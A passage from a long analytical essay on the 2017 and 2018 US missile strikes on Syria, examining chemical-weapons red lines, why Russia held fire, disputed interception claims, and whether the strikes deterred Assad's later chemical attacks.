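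The hardest question was whether Syria's use of chlorine, a common industrial chemical it could lawfully own but not use as a weapon, would bring more strikes. When a reporter asked Mattis on the night of the 2018 strike whether a small chlorine attack would be enough, he said only that the government was consulting its allies and constantly reviewing the evidence. The next morning reporters asked White twice whether chlorine was a new red line, and she talked about Assad's record instead. She also declined to say whether the trigger for more strikes would be another chemical attack or retaliation against the allies.

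Past behaviour was not much clearer. The table shows attacks that officials listed on the White House call, together with the attack at Khan Shaykhun.

| Date | Chemical, as assessed by the US government | US missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Yes |
| 29 April to 6 May 2017 | Chlorine, probably up to three times | No |
| 18 November 2017 | Sarin | No |
| 22 January 2018 | Chlorine | No |
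| 7 April 2018 | Chlorine and sarin | Yes |

The list is incomplete. The Justice Department's opinion says the government had identified more than fifteen chemical attacks since June 2017 in Eastern Ghouta alone. The OPCW later found no nerve agent at Douma, but Trump was acting on what his government believed in April 2018.

The United States did not respond with missiles to the sarin attack in November, so it was not simply punishing sarin and tolerating chlorine. When a reporter asked why Douma was different, an official cited the photographs, the eyewitness accounts and the failure of a year of diplomacy. Assad and Moscow had to infer the unspoken rule, which seems to have been that the United States would strike after an attack that killed dozens of people and left strong public evidence.

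Officials had decent reasons to be vague. Syrian commanders would have taken a statement that only sarin counted as permission to use chlorine. Promising to answer every chlorine attack would have committed the United States to firing missiles over small incidents that were hard to prove. Keeping Assad uncertain may well have been sensible, but it also meant that after another strike, Russian officials would not have known whether Washington was enforcing its condition or using it as an excuse. The record should have reassured them more than the speeches, because the United States had let most of the attacks pass.

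Another weakness was that the United States decided for itself whether Syria had broken the condition. An independent finding would have made the promise easier to check, but the finding on Douma did not come until January 2023. Waiting nearly five years to respond would have made the threat a weak deterrent.

The condition also depended on people whom Moscow did not fully control. White said that what happened next depended partly on "what the Russian government decides to enable", so she was in effect asking Russia to restrain Assad. Russia publicly denied that Syria had carried out the attacks. On 11 April 2017 Putin said that opponents of Assad were preparing to plant chemicals in the southern suburbs of Damascus and blame the government. If he believed this, the American promise must have looked dangerous to him, because it gave the rebels a way to provoke American strikes on Assad.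 The Russian account was very probably false, but the promise could reassure Russian officials only if they trusted Washington to judge correctly who had used gas, and they said emphatically that they did not.

### Lavrov's understanding with Tillerson

Tillerson visited Moscow on 12 April 2017, five days after the Shayrat strike. Two days later, Lavrov told the visiting Syrian foreign minister that Russia and the United States had reached a shared understanding during Tillerson's visit that such strikes would not happen again, according to DW's *Russia, Iran warn US against new Syria attacks* (2017). The State Department's acting spokesman, Mark Toner, however, said Tillerson had explained that there were "no subsequent targets after the missile strike" but had not ruled out future action. A larger attack hit Syria on 14 April 2018, exactly a year after Lavrov's statement.

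Lavrov probably turned a statement that the operation was over into a promise that there would never be another, because he had a worried ally in front of him. Tillerson may also have been more reassuring in private than his spokesman admitted, and no public record of the meeting settles the question. Either way, Toner corrected Lavrov promptly, and the day before the meeting Mattis had threatened a "stiff price" for further chemical attacks. The 2018 strike therefore carried out a threat that officials had made publicly in the same week as the supposed promise, and it does not show that Washington broke its word.

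The assurance that military policy had not changed is harder to judge. By late June American aircraft had bombed the convoy near al-Tanf and shot down the Syrian Su-22, both close to American troops or their partners. They had not attacked another Syrian air base or tried to bring down the government. Most of what Tillerson and Mattis said in April 2017 was reasonably accurate, though Moscow could fairly complain that American forces had fought Assad's side a good deal despite the assurance of "no change".

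The episode shows how fragile a spoken assurance is. Within days, the two governments disagreed about what Tillerson had said, and they had no joint text to check. By April 2018 Tillerson and McMaster had both left the administration, so Moscow could not hold either of them to anything he had said a year earlier.

### Trump's later account

In September 2020, Trump said he would rather have "taken him out", referring to Assad. If that was true, the president had wanted to kill Assad in 2017 while his officials were telling the world that the strike had a single purpose. Their statements would still have described the military's orders accurately, but they would have been a poor guide to what the president might order next.

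Moscow would then have needed to know which side was likely to win the next argument in Washington, and it could not have learned that from public statements. Mattis could truthfully say that there was a single purpose because he had helped limit it to one, but he could not promise that he would still be defence secretary after the next gas attack, or that Trump would listen to him again.

The remark may not be reliable, because it contradicts Trump's 2018 denial and each version suited him when he gave it. His later conduct is probably better evidence. Mattis left the Pentagon at the end of 2018, and Trump never ordered an attack on Assad in the remaining two years of his term. Either he had wanted one less than he later claimed, or Mattis was not the only thing stopping him.

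## How Russia responded and why it held fire

As far as is publicly known, Russian forces in Syria did not shoot at the American missiles in 2017 or 2018. Before the 2018 strike, Russian officials said their forces might do so, and afterwards they said Syria had not needed their help.

### Threats before the second strike

The most important warning came from Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, on 13 March 2018, more than three weeks before the gas attack on Douma. The Moscow Times (2018) reported him as saying that Russia would take "retaliatory measures against both the missiles and missile launchers" if the lives of Russian servicemen were under threat. Striking the launchers would have meant attacking ships and aircraft with American crews.

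Gerasimov's condition was broad. According to Armenpress' *Russia ready to respond to possible US airstrikes in Damascus*, he also said that many Russian advisers and servicemen were in Damascus and at Syrian defence facilities, so an attack on the Syrian defence ministry could have met the condition. But the warning covered only Russia's official armed forces, not private contractors, as The National Interest's *Russia Sends a Chilling Warning to America over Syria* pointed out. Five weeks earlier, American aircraft had killed many Russian contractors at Khasham, and Moscow had not retaliated.

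A month later Alexander Zasypkin, Russia's ambassador to Lebanon, dropped the condition. He told al-Manar, the Lebanese group Hezbollah's television channel, that Russia would shoot down any American missiles and hit the places they came from, and said he was quoting Putin. In the same remarks he said that a clash "should be ruled out" and that Russia was ready to negotiate, according to WHYY's *Trump tells Russia*. Trump responded within hours, telling Russia to get ready.

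The day after the interview, the risk consultancy Stratfor (2018) wrote that such threats fit an old Russian pattern and were unlikely to change American plans. General Gerasimov was a better guide to Russian policy than the ambassador. Baev (2018) writes in *US Again Calls Russia's Bluff on Syria* that Gerasimov made no new threats that April and that counter-strikes on American ships and aircraft were "never a realistic option".

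Two Russian senators had described much the same policy a year earlier, just after the strike on Shayrat. Viktor Ozerov, who headed the upper house's defence committee, said that Russian forces were in Syria to fight terrorism and had no mandate to defend it from outside threats. "We're not going to intercept anything," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Shoot Down Any U.S. Missiles* (2017). Vladimir Jabarov said two days later that Russia would use its air defences in Syria only to protect Russian military sites, Forecast International (2017) reported. Neither senator commanded troops or decided when the army fired, but their statements and Gerasimov's are consistent with a policy of defending Russia's own people and leaving Syria's air defences to protect Syria.

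### What Russia did instead

Russia condemned the 2017 strike as an "act of aggression", suspended the air-safety memorandum and promised to improve Syria's air defences. It did not suspend the memorandum after the 2018 strike. McKenzie said the next morning that officers were using the deconfliction line as usual.

In a statement on 14 April 2018, Putin again accused the United States of aggression against a sovereign state and said it had used a staged chemical attack as a pretext. He recalled Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya and said that "history will set things right". The same day, the Security Council held an emergency meeting at Russia's request and rejected a Russian resolution condemning the strike. Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said there would be consequences and that insulting Russia's president was "unacceptable and inadmissible". OSW described the reaction as routine,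 fairly restrained and weaker than in 2017, although the strike had been nearly twice as large.

Colonel General Sergei Rudskoy, the General Staff's head of operations, said Russian air defences were on alert and fighters were patrolling. According to Joint Forces' *Syria ~ President Putin and Russian General Staff*, he said Russian radars had tracked all the American and British launches but had not detected the French aircraft. He also said that no missile had entered the area Russian systems were defending and that those systems had not fired.

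McKenzie also said he had no indication that Russia had "employed" its air defences. When a reporter took this to mean that the systems had been switched off, McKenzie corrected him. The US and Russian militaries agreed that the Russians watched and did not shoot. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that this is true, because they disagreed about almost everything else that happened that night.

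The Russian and Pentagon accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted. In the Russian account, it ran from 3:42 to 5:10 a.m., while McKenzie said all the missiles landed within a minute or two of four o'clock. The Russian times may include launches and the Syrian firing that followed the last impact. If Russian officers still thought the attack was continuing at five o'clock, they had much longer to worry about where it was going than the Pentagon's account suggests.

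Rudskoy's main threat of a lasting response was that Russia might reconsider selling S-300 air-defence missiles to Syria "and other countries". Lavrov repeated it to the BBC two days later. Israel objected, and its defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, said that Israel would act against the missiles if anyone used them against its aircraft (Shaikh, 2018, *Russia To Supply Syrian Government With S-300*). Russia did not commit to supplying them until a Syrian missile hit the Russian Il-20 that September, so for five months the threat allowed Moscow to respond publicly without having to act.

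### The missiles Syria claimed to have shot down

After both strikes the Russian defence ministry said that most of the missiles had failed. In 2017 its spokesman, Major General Igor Konashenkov, said that only 23 of the 59 Tomahawks had reached Shayrat and that nobody knew where the rest had fallen, and he called the strike's effectiveness "very low" (TASS 2017). In 2018 the ministry said that Syrian crews had shot down 71 of 103 missiles, while McKenzie said that they had shot down none of 105. RFE/RL's *Missile Dissonance* notes that the Pentagon counted only about forty Syrian interceptors, far fewer than the 71 missiles Russia said they had destroyed.

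The Russian figures are inconsistent. Rudskoy's list of targets on 14 April accounts for 101 missiles, two fewer than his own total. On 16 April Konashenkov added two missiles aimed at the Tiyas airfield and said that Syria had shot down both. He also reduced the number shot down around the research sites from seven to five, so the total stayed at 71. His table of hits by each type of weapon, which DefesaNet's *Russia says Complet success hitting Allied Missiles* (2018) reproduces, adds up to 72. It lists 24 hits from 25 shots for the Pantsir, a modern Russian-made system, but Rudskoy had left the Pantsir off his list of the systems that took part. Early reports of a battle often need correcting, but it is suspicious that the total stayed the same when its parts changed.

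Konashenkov also argued that most of the missiles must have been aimed at airfields and shot down on the way. He said that ten missiles would have been plenty for each declared target, since the targets were ordinary buildings above ground and a Tomahawk carries up to half a tonne of explosive, and that the sites showed too few craters and fragments for the number of missiles the allies claimed. But the allies probably fired extra missiles to allow for losses, and the airfields would also be undamaged if nobody had attacked them.

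The American account is much more likely to be right about the targets and the lack of successful interceptions. Its claim that every missile worked perfectly deserves more caution, because Votel had corrected a similar claim about Shayrat.

The Russian claims are also hard to use as evidence of what Moscow believed. According to Konashenkov, 73 of the 103 missiles were aimed at airfields, and the United States had tried to cripple the Syrian air force while pretending to attack a chemical programme. Russian commanders who believed this should have been very worried about the next night, but Russia did nothing to suggest that it expected a larger attack. The claims probably served to deflect questions about why Russian forces nearby had not fired, by crediting Syrian crews with beating off the attack using old Soviet weapons and Russian training.

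### Four explanations for Russian restraint

Russian officials and outside analysts give several reasons why Russia held fire, and each suggests somewhat different things about what else it would have done.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Moscow believed the American aims were limited | Alarm falls as evidence of limits arrives, and a wider attack would bring a stronger response |
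| Russian threats had already shaped the target list | American planners drop targets after the threats that they would have accepted before |
| Russia could not stop the missiles, or would have lost a local fight | Russia holds fire even in a wider attack, but may hit back somewhere it has the advantage |
| The stakes were too small | Little alarm beforehand, and no response unless Assad's survival or Russia's bases are at risk |

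#### Moscow believed the aims were limited

Baev describes a week of high anxiety in Moscow about possible strikes on Russian equipment or advisers, followed by "a deep sigh of relief" when the attack turned out to be limited. He thinks the Kremlin's main assumption afterwards was that the strike was not part of any wider American strategy. *In Syria, Moscow Is Defending a Narrative, Not a Country* (Trudolyubov, 2018) says more cautiously that the limited scope "may have come as a relief".

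Both writers inferred Moscow's thinking from the outside. If they are right, Russian officials were reassured mainly by the strike itself, because if they had fully trusted the American messages beforehand, they would have had little to be relieved about. Baev also thinks the week's delay before the strike was useful, since it gave the panic time to fade and let commanders discuss the risks over the deconfliction channels.

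OSW suggests nearly the opposite, that Moscow reacted mildly because it feared the United States was ready to escalate with more attacks on Syria or more sanctions on Russia. Officials could have been relieved on Saturday and still afraid of what would happen if they provoked Trump. In that case, they believed that this attack was over, but not that American aims would stay limited.

#### Russian threats had already shaped the target list

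Joshua Yaffa argued in the New Yorker that Russia had made up for its military weakness with "a measured dose of faux insanity". Axios' *Russia may have bluffed its way out of a direct hit* (2018) summarises his case, including the point that the three sites housed no Russian troops and mattered little to Russian operations.

Fear of Russia clearly affected the American decision. Cooper reports that Trump's advisers warned him that too aggressive a response could start a wider war with Russia. But American planners had already tried to avoid hitting Russians at Shayrat, eleven months before Gerasimov's warning. The presence of Russian soldiers in Syria may have been enough to protect the places where they lived, even without the warning.

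The best argument that Russia's threats influenced the United States is that it struck a base with Russians on it in 2017 but avoided such places in 2018. But the Pentagon gave a different reason for the change, and Trump may not have needed much persuading. Derek Chollet, a defence official under Obama, told Cooper that Trump "just wants the big show" and that Mattis was "probably pushing on an open door".

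Moscow also had an obvious reason to promote this explanation. OSW lists the claim that Russian warnings had frightened Washington among the themes of a Russian disinformation campaign, and Lavrov made the same claim more politely when he spoke of red lines. The threats may have made the United States more cautious, but the public evidence does not show how much. Comparing the Pentagon's target lists from before and after 13 March 2018 would be much more informative than anything officials have said since.

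#### Russia could not have stopped the missiles

Russia's most advanced air-defence system in Syria, the S-400, can hit high-flying aircraft up to 250 kilometres away. Cruise missiles fly so low that the curve of the Earth hides them from a radar on the ground until they are close. A standard approximation for the distance at which they appear, in kilometres, is

4.1 × (√antenna height + √missile height),

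with both heights in metres. A radar antenna 10 metres up would first see a missile flying at 30 metres from about 35 kilometres away. A Tomahawk covers that distance in less than two and a half minutes.

Russian specialists made this point within days of the 2017 strike. Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel and air-defence expert, said Shayrat was about 200 kilometres from the S-400s near Latakia. Igor Maltsev, a retired general who had been chief of staff of the air-defence troops, said Russian systems there and at Tartus did not have even a theoretical chance of stopping the Tomahawks. According to *Russian Air Defense and the US Strike on Al-Shayrat*, he thought protecting that one airfield would take four or five S-400 battalions, additional radars and a regiment of fighters. Both men were defending the reputation of Russian equipment, but the positions of the airfield and the air defences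 support their argument.

After the 2018 strike, RUSI's *Could Russian S-400s Protect Syria Against Cruise Missiles?* estimated what the S-400s could have done against missiles within their range. Russia had eight launchers in Syria with four missiles each, for a total of 32 shots. RUSI expected every ten shots to bring down four to six cruise missiles, or between 12 and 19 in all. Even if all 105 of the allies' missiles had come within range, at least 86 would have got through. Reloading normally takes fifty minutes, and the attack lasted two. Each unit's targeting radar also covers only a 90 to 120 degree sector, so if missiles had arrived from the Mediterranean and the Gulf at the same time, the crew would have had to choose which to target.

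Russia would also have had trouble carrying out Gerasimov's threat against the launchers. RUSI considered the S-400 little danger to American warships. Syria had Russian-supplied coastal missiles that could reach 300 kilometres or more with help from aircraft, but only about 120 when flying low enough to get past a fleet's defences. Most of the Tomahawks came from ships far beyond the range of these coastal missiles. Russia would have needed forces from outside Syria to hit those ships, and the fight would no longer have been local.

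Aircraft were more exposed because they usually fly high enough for radar to detect them from far away. OSW says the attack took place inside the area where the Russian systems operated. That may be true of the systems' maximum range, and it is compatible with Rudskoy's statement that no missile came near enough to engage. It is unclear whether any allied aircraft came within range.

Firing on US forces would also have been dangerous for Russia. Weiss and Ng write that American forces could always have destroyed Russia's air defences in Syria, although neither side wanted a direct fight. Russia had only thirty to forty combat aircraft and no more than 6,000 ground troops in Syria. It could have killed some Americans, but it would very probably have lost its position in the country if the United States had fought back with all its forces in the region.

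#### The stakes were too small

The airfield hit in 2017 and the three laboratories and stores hit in 2018 were not worth much to Russia. Sokolsky and Miller (2018) wrote in *Five Takeaways on Donald Trump's Syria Attack* that the second strike would not change the balance on the battlefield. When asked whether it had, McKenzie did not claim that it had. Assad's troops kept Eastern Ghouta, which they had just captured. Baev thought Moscow had every reason to expect the Syrian government to absorb the damage, provided nothing heavier followed.

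A clash would also have hurt interests that mattered more to Russia. New American sanctions had shaken its economy and the rouble that month. According to OSW, the Kremlin still hoped that a planned meeting between Putin and Trump would improve relations.

The stakes were small only because the strike was small, which weakens this explanation. Russia had gone to war in 2015 to keep Assad in power, so an attack meant to remove him would have threatened what it had gained. A Russian official could dismiss the destruction of Barzah as unimportant only if he thought the attack would end there. The low-stakes explanation therefore still depends partly on Russia believing that US aims were limited.

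### Evidence that separates the explanations

If Baev is right about the anxious week, low stakes cannot fully explain why Russia held fire. Officials who thought no likely attack would matter much would not have been so relieved to see a small one. Their anxiety is easier to explain if they did not know how far the United States would go.

Radar coverage also does not fully explain Russia's restraint, because Russia could have responded without shooting down cruise missiles, for example by bombing the rebel groups that Washington supported. Baev calls these groups "easy targets" and notes that Gerasimov did not even threaten them. Russia may have feared that attacking them would also bring American retaliation, or it may have thought the matter closed.

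When an American pilot shot down the Syrian Su-22 in June 2017, the Russian fighter pilots overhead could easily see him but did not fire. Russia also did not carry out its later threat against coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates. Weiss and Ng conclude that Russia used its long-range air defences in Syria largely for signalling and seldom pointed targeting radars at foreign jets. Russia was evidently reluctant to shoot at Americans even when the targets were not flying too low.

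These cases are also a reason not to give American assurances too much credit for Russia's restraint. Russia stayed out after the Su-22 shootdown and after Khasham, although the United States had not reassured it with anything like a declared one-night operation. But the United States was defending troops or partners both times, so Moscow could see a motive other than overthrowing Assad.

Russia most likely held fire while the missiles were in the air mainly because it could not have stopped them and the targets were not worth starting a fight it would probably lose. The visible limits of the strikes probably mattered more over the following days, when they gave Moscow little reason to retaliate in another way. The claim that Russian threats saved Russian soldiers has the weakest support, though the threats probably reinforced existing American caution.

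This analysis rests on two attacks that ended quickly. A second and third night of missiles, especially against Syrian air defences or headquarters, would have been the best test of why Russia held fire. Weakness would have been the better explanation if Russia had still not fired, while a decision to shoot would have made it much more likely that Russia had earlier held back because it judged American aims to be limited.

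### Which limits were hard to fake

If Russian beliefs about American aims had at least some effect on Russia's response, the most useful limits were costly signals that Russia could see in time. Russian commanders had only minutes to decide whether to shoot at missiles in flight, but their government had days to decide whether to retaliate. The table ranks the main features of the strikes with both decisions in mind. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows could reasonably change places.

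| Rank | Feature | How hard to fake | When Russia could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The record of stopping after Shayrat | Hard, because it took a year to build | Before the 2018 strike |
| 2 | Explicit notice in 2017 | Fairly hard, because a long campaign needs surprise | Before the missiles landed |
| 3 | Most or all of Syria's air defences left alone | Hard for a campaign with aircraft, easier with missiles alone | After the impacts |
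| 4 | No second attack on later nights | Easy for a day, hard for weeks | Days or weeks later |
| 5 | A short list of targets tied to chemical weapons | Moderately hard | After the impacts |
| 6 | Airspace calls and avoiding Russians in 2018 | Easy, because any attacker would want to avoid them | Calls before, targets after |
| 7 | Official statements of a narrow purpose | Very easy | Mostly after the impacts |

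The 2017 record ranks first because it was the only signal that was both hard to fake and visible well before Russia had to decide how to respond. But some of the officials behind it had left by April 2018, and it did not yet exist during the first strike, when explicit warning was the best signal Russia received in time. Warning ranks lower because even an attacker planning a long campaign might give up surprise on the first night to avoid killing Russians.

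For the later decision about retaliation, the untouched air defences would move to the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Russian analyst starts with a 20 percent belief that a campaign is beginning. A state starting a campaign would leave the air-defence network alone only 10 percent of the time, while a state making a limited strike would do so 90 percent of the time. After seeing an untouched network, the analyst should believe in a campaign with a probability of

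(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3 percent.

Now suppose that he hears only a promise that the attack is limited. A state starting a campaign would make that promise 90 percent of the time, since lying costs it little, and a state making a limited strike would always make it. His belief should then fall to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 1.00) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18 percent.

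The promise hardly changes his mind because an honest state would make it only slightly more often than a dishonest one, in a ratio of ten to nine. The air defences are much stronger evidence because the ratio for them is nine to one.

A Russian commander would hear the US promise of a limited strike before he could see the best evidence for it, such as undamaged radars, and he would have to decide whether to fire before the missiles landed. For example, he might open fire if he thought the chance of a campaign was above 15 percent. At 18 percent he would fire, even though the undamaged radars would have lowered his estimate to 3 percent a few minutes later.

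The 10 percent figure suits a campaign with aircraft but is too low for one fought with stand-off weapons. If a state planning several nights of missiles would leave the network alone 60 percent of the time, the analyst's belief falls only to about 14 percent.

### What two peaceful outcomes can show

An obvious objection to this ranking is that Russia did not fight back after either strike, so nobody can compare their features with those of a strike that led to a fight. Both attacks could have been much more dangerous than they look now. If each had carried an independent 30 percent chance of a clash with Russia, the chance of avoiding one both times would still have been 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7).

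The objection is right that the two strikes cannot show that leaving air defences alone, or any other single feature, kept Russia out. But they can show that some features were not necessary. By the Pentagon's account, the United States gave Russia no advance notice in 2018 and the two sides still did not fight, so explicit notice is not always needed. It may have been needed at Shayrat in 2017, where Russians were on the base. Gerasimov's warning in March 2018 also cannot explain why Russia held fire in 2017.

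Other incidents in Syria ended differently from the 2017 and 2018 strikes, though none led to war. After Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in November 2015, Russia sent more air defences to Syria. After the coalition bombed Syrian troops near Deir ez-Zor in September 2016, the ceasefire collapsed, though it was already in trouble. The loss of the Il-20 led to the delivery of S-300s. Russia retaliated against others for these incidents without shooting at their forces. This weakens the case that American precautions alone prevented a war in 2017 and 2018, but makes it more plausible that they prevented some smaller form of retaliation.

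The ranking also does not depend on the outcomes. It orders the signals by how convincing a sensible Russian officer should have found them, given how much a dishonest attacker would have given up by sending them. It does not show whether the officers on duty at Khmeimim reasoned that way. Their logs and the General Staff's orders for those two nights would be strong evidence on this, but Russia has published neither.

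## What the strikes achieved and what restraint cost

American officials said both strikes were meant to stop Assad from using chemical weapons. His forces used them again after the first strike. After the second, his forces seem to have almost stopped using them, but by then Assad was also winning the war.

### The damage at Shayrat

The American and Russian accounts of the 2017 strike hardly overlap.

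| Who counted | Hits | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| US military, first reports | 58 of 59 missiles | About 20 |
| Votel, four days later | 57 of 59 aim points | No figure |
| Russian defence ministry | 23 of 59 missiles | 6 |
| Russian television, citing a Syrian source | No figure | 9 |
| ImageSat International, an Israeli satellite-imagery company | At least 44 targets | No figure |

ImageSat found from pictures taken within ten hours of the strike that missiles had hit some of the 44 targets more than once. Russia's count of 23 hits is almost certainly wrong, because 23 missiles could hardly have done that.

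The Russian count of aircraft is harder to dismiss, because a satellite picture may show a hole in a shelter roof but not whether a working jet was underneath. Russian television said all nine aircraft had been out of service. Mattis said Syria had lost about 20 percent of its operational aircraft, which implies a working fleet of only about a hundred if it lost twenty. If most of the wrecks were jets awaiting repair, the loss of working aircraft was much smaller.

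Syrian jets took off from Shayrat again within hours, and some of them bombed Khan Shaykhun. The runway was intact, and US officials had not listed it as a target. Mattis said the base could no longer refuel or rearm aircraft. He may have been right, since a few jets could have taken on fuel and bombs beforehand or elsewhere. But the punishment looked light because jets from the base bombed the same town on the day of the US strike.

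On 19 April two US defence officials said that Syria had moved most of its combat aircraft to the Russian base at Khmeimim shortly after the strike. This was probably the largest military drawback of American restraint in 2017, because the strike had left most of the Syrian fleet intact and the United States could no longer attack it without bombing Russians. The move may also have helped Washington, since Russian officers now shared an airfield with Syrian ground crews and Moscow would have found it more awkward to deny knowing about a sarin flight.

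The strike also temporarily disrupted the war against Islamic State. After Russia suspended the air-safety memorandum, Belgium stopped flying missions over Syria and the United States limited its air strikes to the most essential ones. Syrian state media reported that the missiles had killed nine civilians, four of them children, in villages near the base.

### How far the 2018 strike set the programme back

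The morning after the 2018 strike, McKenzie said that destroying Barzah would set the Syrian chemical programme back "for years". Dana White went further, saying the allies had significantly degraded Assad's ability "to ever use chemical weapons again".

McKenzie was more careful under questioning. Reporters asked him three times what share of the programme the three sites represented, and he would not give one. According to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, he said "a residual element" remained, and he did not rule out that Syria would rebuild the programme or carry out another chemical attack. One reporter pointed out that the Pentagon had thought Shayrat was "right back at it" a couple of months after the 2017 strike. McKenzie replied that destroying research and production equipment was far more damaging than hitting an airfield.

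OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice in 2017. In March 2018, about three weeks before the strike, the organisation reported that samples from the second visit contained no scheduled chemicals (those on the Chemical Weapons Convention's control lists). The inspectors had also seen nothing there inconsistent with Syria's obligations. McKenzie, however, said Barzah had probably contained some chemical and nerve agents on the night of the strike.

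Both statements could be true. The second visit had ended almost five months before the strike, and a laboratory can move a small stock before inspectors arrive. Chlorine is not on the control lists, so clean samples could not show whether anybody at Barzah was designing chlorine weapons. When inspectors returned in November 2018, they detected a scheduled chemical at Barzah that Syria did not explain to their satisfaction. This finding gives some support to American suspicions about the site but does not show that the missiles set Syria's work back by years.

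### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

In December 2023, more than five years after the second strike, a UN official told the Security Council that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons still could not be considered accurate and complete (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). Assad was still in power, and his government had allowed only limited inspections. Inspectors gained much better access after he fell a year later.

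Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) adds that more than 100 others may have been involved. Inspectors began visiting them in March 2025 and had reached more than twenty by May 2026. Many of the rest may turn out to be minor or unrelated to chemical weapons. But even if only a quarter of the suspected locations mattered, the programme was spread over many more sites than the three the allies struck in 2018.

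In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Syria's representative to the OPCW said the team had found more than 70 bombs and rockets, as well as raw ingredients for sarin. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* notes that these details come from the Syrian side, though the OPCW has confirmed finding undeclared munitions and materials. In June Syria declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

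The US representative told the Security Council in September that the finds included empty M4000 aerial bombs similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs the month before. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that these bombs were in a category for unfilled munitions, so they do not prove on their own that Assad could still have carried out a sarin attack.

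Laboratories have also detected chemical warfare agents in samples that inspectors took from deteriorated, buried barrels. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after being reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Of the 26 questions the OPCW has raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026. Those 19 involve potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

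These finds weaken the claim that the 2018 strike crippled the programme. But they make it somewhat more likely that the strikes deterred Assad. If he still had the bombs and the ingredients, it is less likely that he stopped using sarin because he lacked the means, and he may have chosen to stop.

### Chemical attacks after each strike

The OPCW has investigated only some of the reported attacks. The table separates its findings from American assessments that it has not confirmed.

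| Date | Place | Chemical | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin | OPCW finding |
| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | OPCW finding |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Joint UN-OPCW finding |
| **7 April 2017** | **Shayrat** | | **First US strike** |
| April 2017 to January 2018 | Several places | Chlorine, and sarin once | US assessments |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | OPCW finding |
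| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | OPCW finding |
| **14 April 2018** | **Barzah and Him Shinshar** | | **Second strike** |
| 19 May 2019 | Kabana, Latakia province | Chlorine | US assessment |

The first strike did not stop chlorine attacks. The OPCW concluded that the Syrian air force used chlorine at Saraqib ten months later, which Damascus denied (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*). Two months after Saraqib, a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people, according to Arab News (*Watchdog blames Syria's air force for deadly chlorine attack*, 2023).

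The United States says Syria used sarin again in November 2017, which would mean the strike did not stop sarin attacks, but the OPCW has not confirmed the claim. In June 2017 the White House said that Syria appeared to be preparing another chemical attack and warned Assad of severe consequences. Two days later Mattis said that Assad seemed to have taken the warning seriously, since no attack had followed. This would be the clearest case of deterrence, but only if the preparations were real, which outsiders cannot check.

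The second strike has a better record. *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), by the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, is the largest independent count of chemical attacks in the war. It confirmed at least 336 and attributed about 98 percent of them to Assad's forces. Gizmodo, citing The Washington Post, reported in February 2019 that none had taken place since the April 2018 strike. The first recorded attack was in late 2012, so there were about five attacks a month on average before the second strike and none in the ten months after it. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance.

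By May 2020 GPPi's dataset had grown to 349 confirmed attacks. The 13 additions may include older attacks that researchers had confirmed in the meantime. According to an analysis published by EA WorldView, there were no new sarin attacks in Syria after 2017 and no new chlorine attacks after 2018. The American claim of a chlorine attack at Kabana contradicts the second finding. The United States announced its conclusion four months after the attack and did not respond with missiles.

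The lack of OPCW findings about attacks after April 2018 is also weak evidence that the attacks ended. By January 2026 its investigators had named those responsible in only seven cases, including one by Islamic State. The most recent finding, in OPCW (2026), concerned chlorine dropped on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, more than nine years earlier, so findings about 2019 could still come.

### The charge that restraint protected Assad

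Critics can argue that the limits that reassured Russia also assured Assad that he would survive. American officials said publicly that they were not trying to overthrow him. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, he lost some aircraft and part of an airfield. After the Douma attack, he lost three chemical sites but gained the rebels' agreement to leave, which came within a day or so of the gas attack. He might well have thought their departure was worth the loss of the sites.

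Assad could also continue the conventional war. At the Pentagon briefing in 2018, a reporter asked why the United States had responded with missiles to a gas attack that killed about 45 people when barrel bombs were killing civilians all the time. White answered that the American mission was to defeat Islamic State, not to take part in the civil war. GPPi found that Syria's chemical attacks were closely tied to its conventional campaign. Al-Bab (2020) reports, for example, that the OPCW traced a chlorine cylinder dropped on a hospital in Ltamenah to a military helicopter. Helicopters also dropped barrel bombs, so destroying helicopters would have reduced both kinds of attack, but it would also have weakened Assad in the civil war, which the United States had promised not to join.

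The official defense of the limited strikes is that Washington wanted only to deter the use of chemical weapons. If Assad had expected the Americans to remove him whatever he did, he would have had less reason not to use them. A much heavier strike would also have raised the risk of war with Russia.

EA WorldView disputes the last point and says the two strikes showed the risk of escalation "could have easily been contained". But neither strike tested how Russia would respond to a larger attack on bases where its soldiers lived.

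The official reply is a convincing argument against killing Assad or bombing air defences that Russians helped to run. It is weaker against intermediate options, such as the 2017 plan to hit several airfields. Those options would have threatened the aircraft that carried out the attacks but not the government's survival. But the best chance to hit the aircraft was probably on the first night, because Syria soon moved most of its combat jets to Khmeimim.

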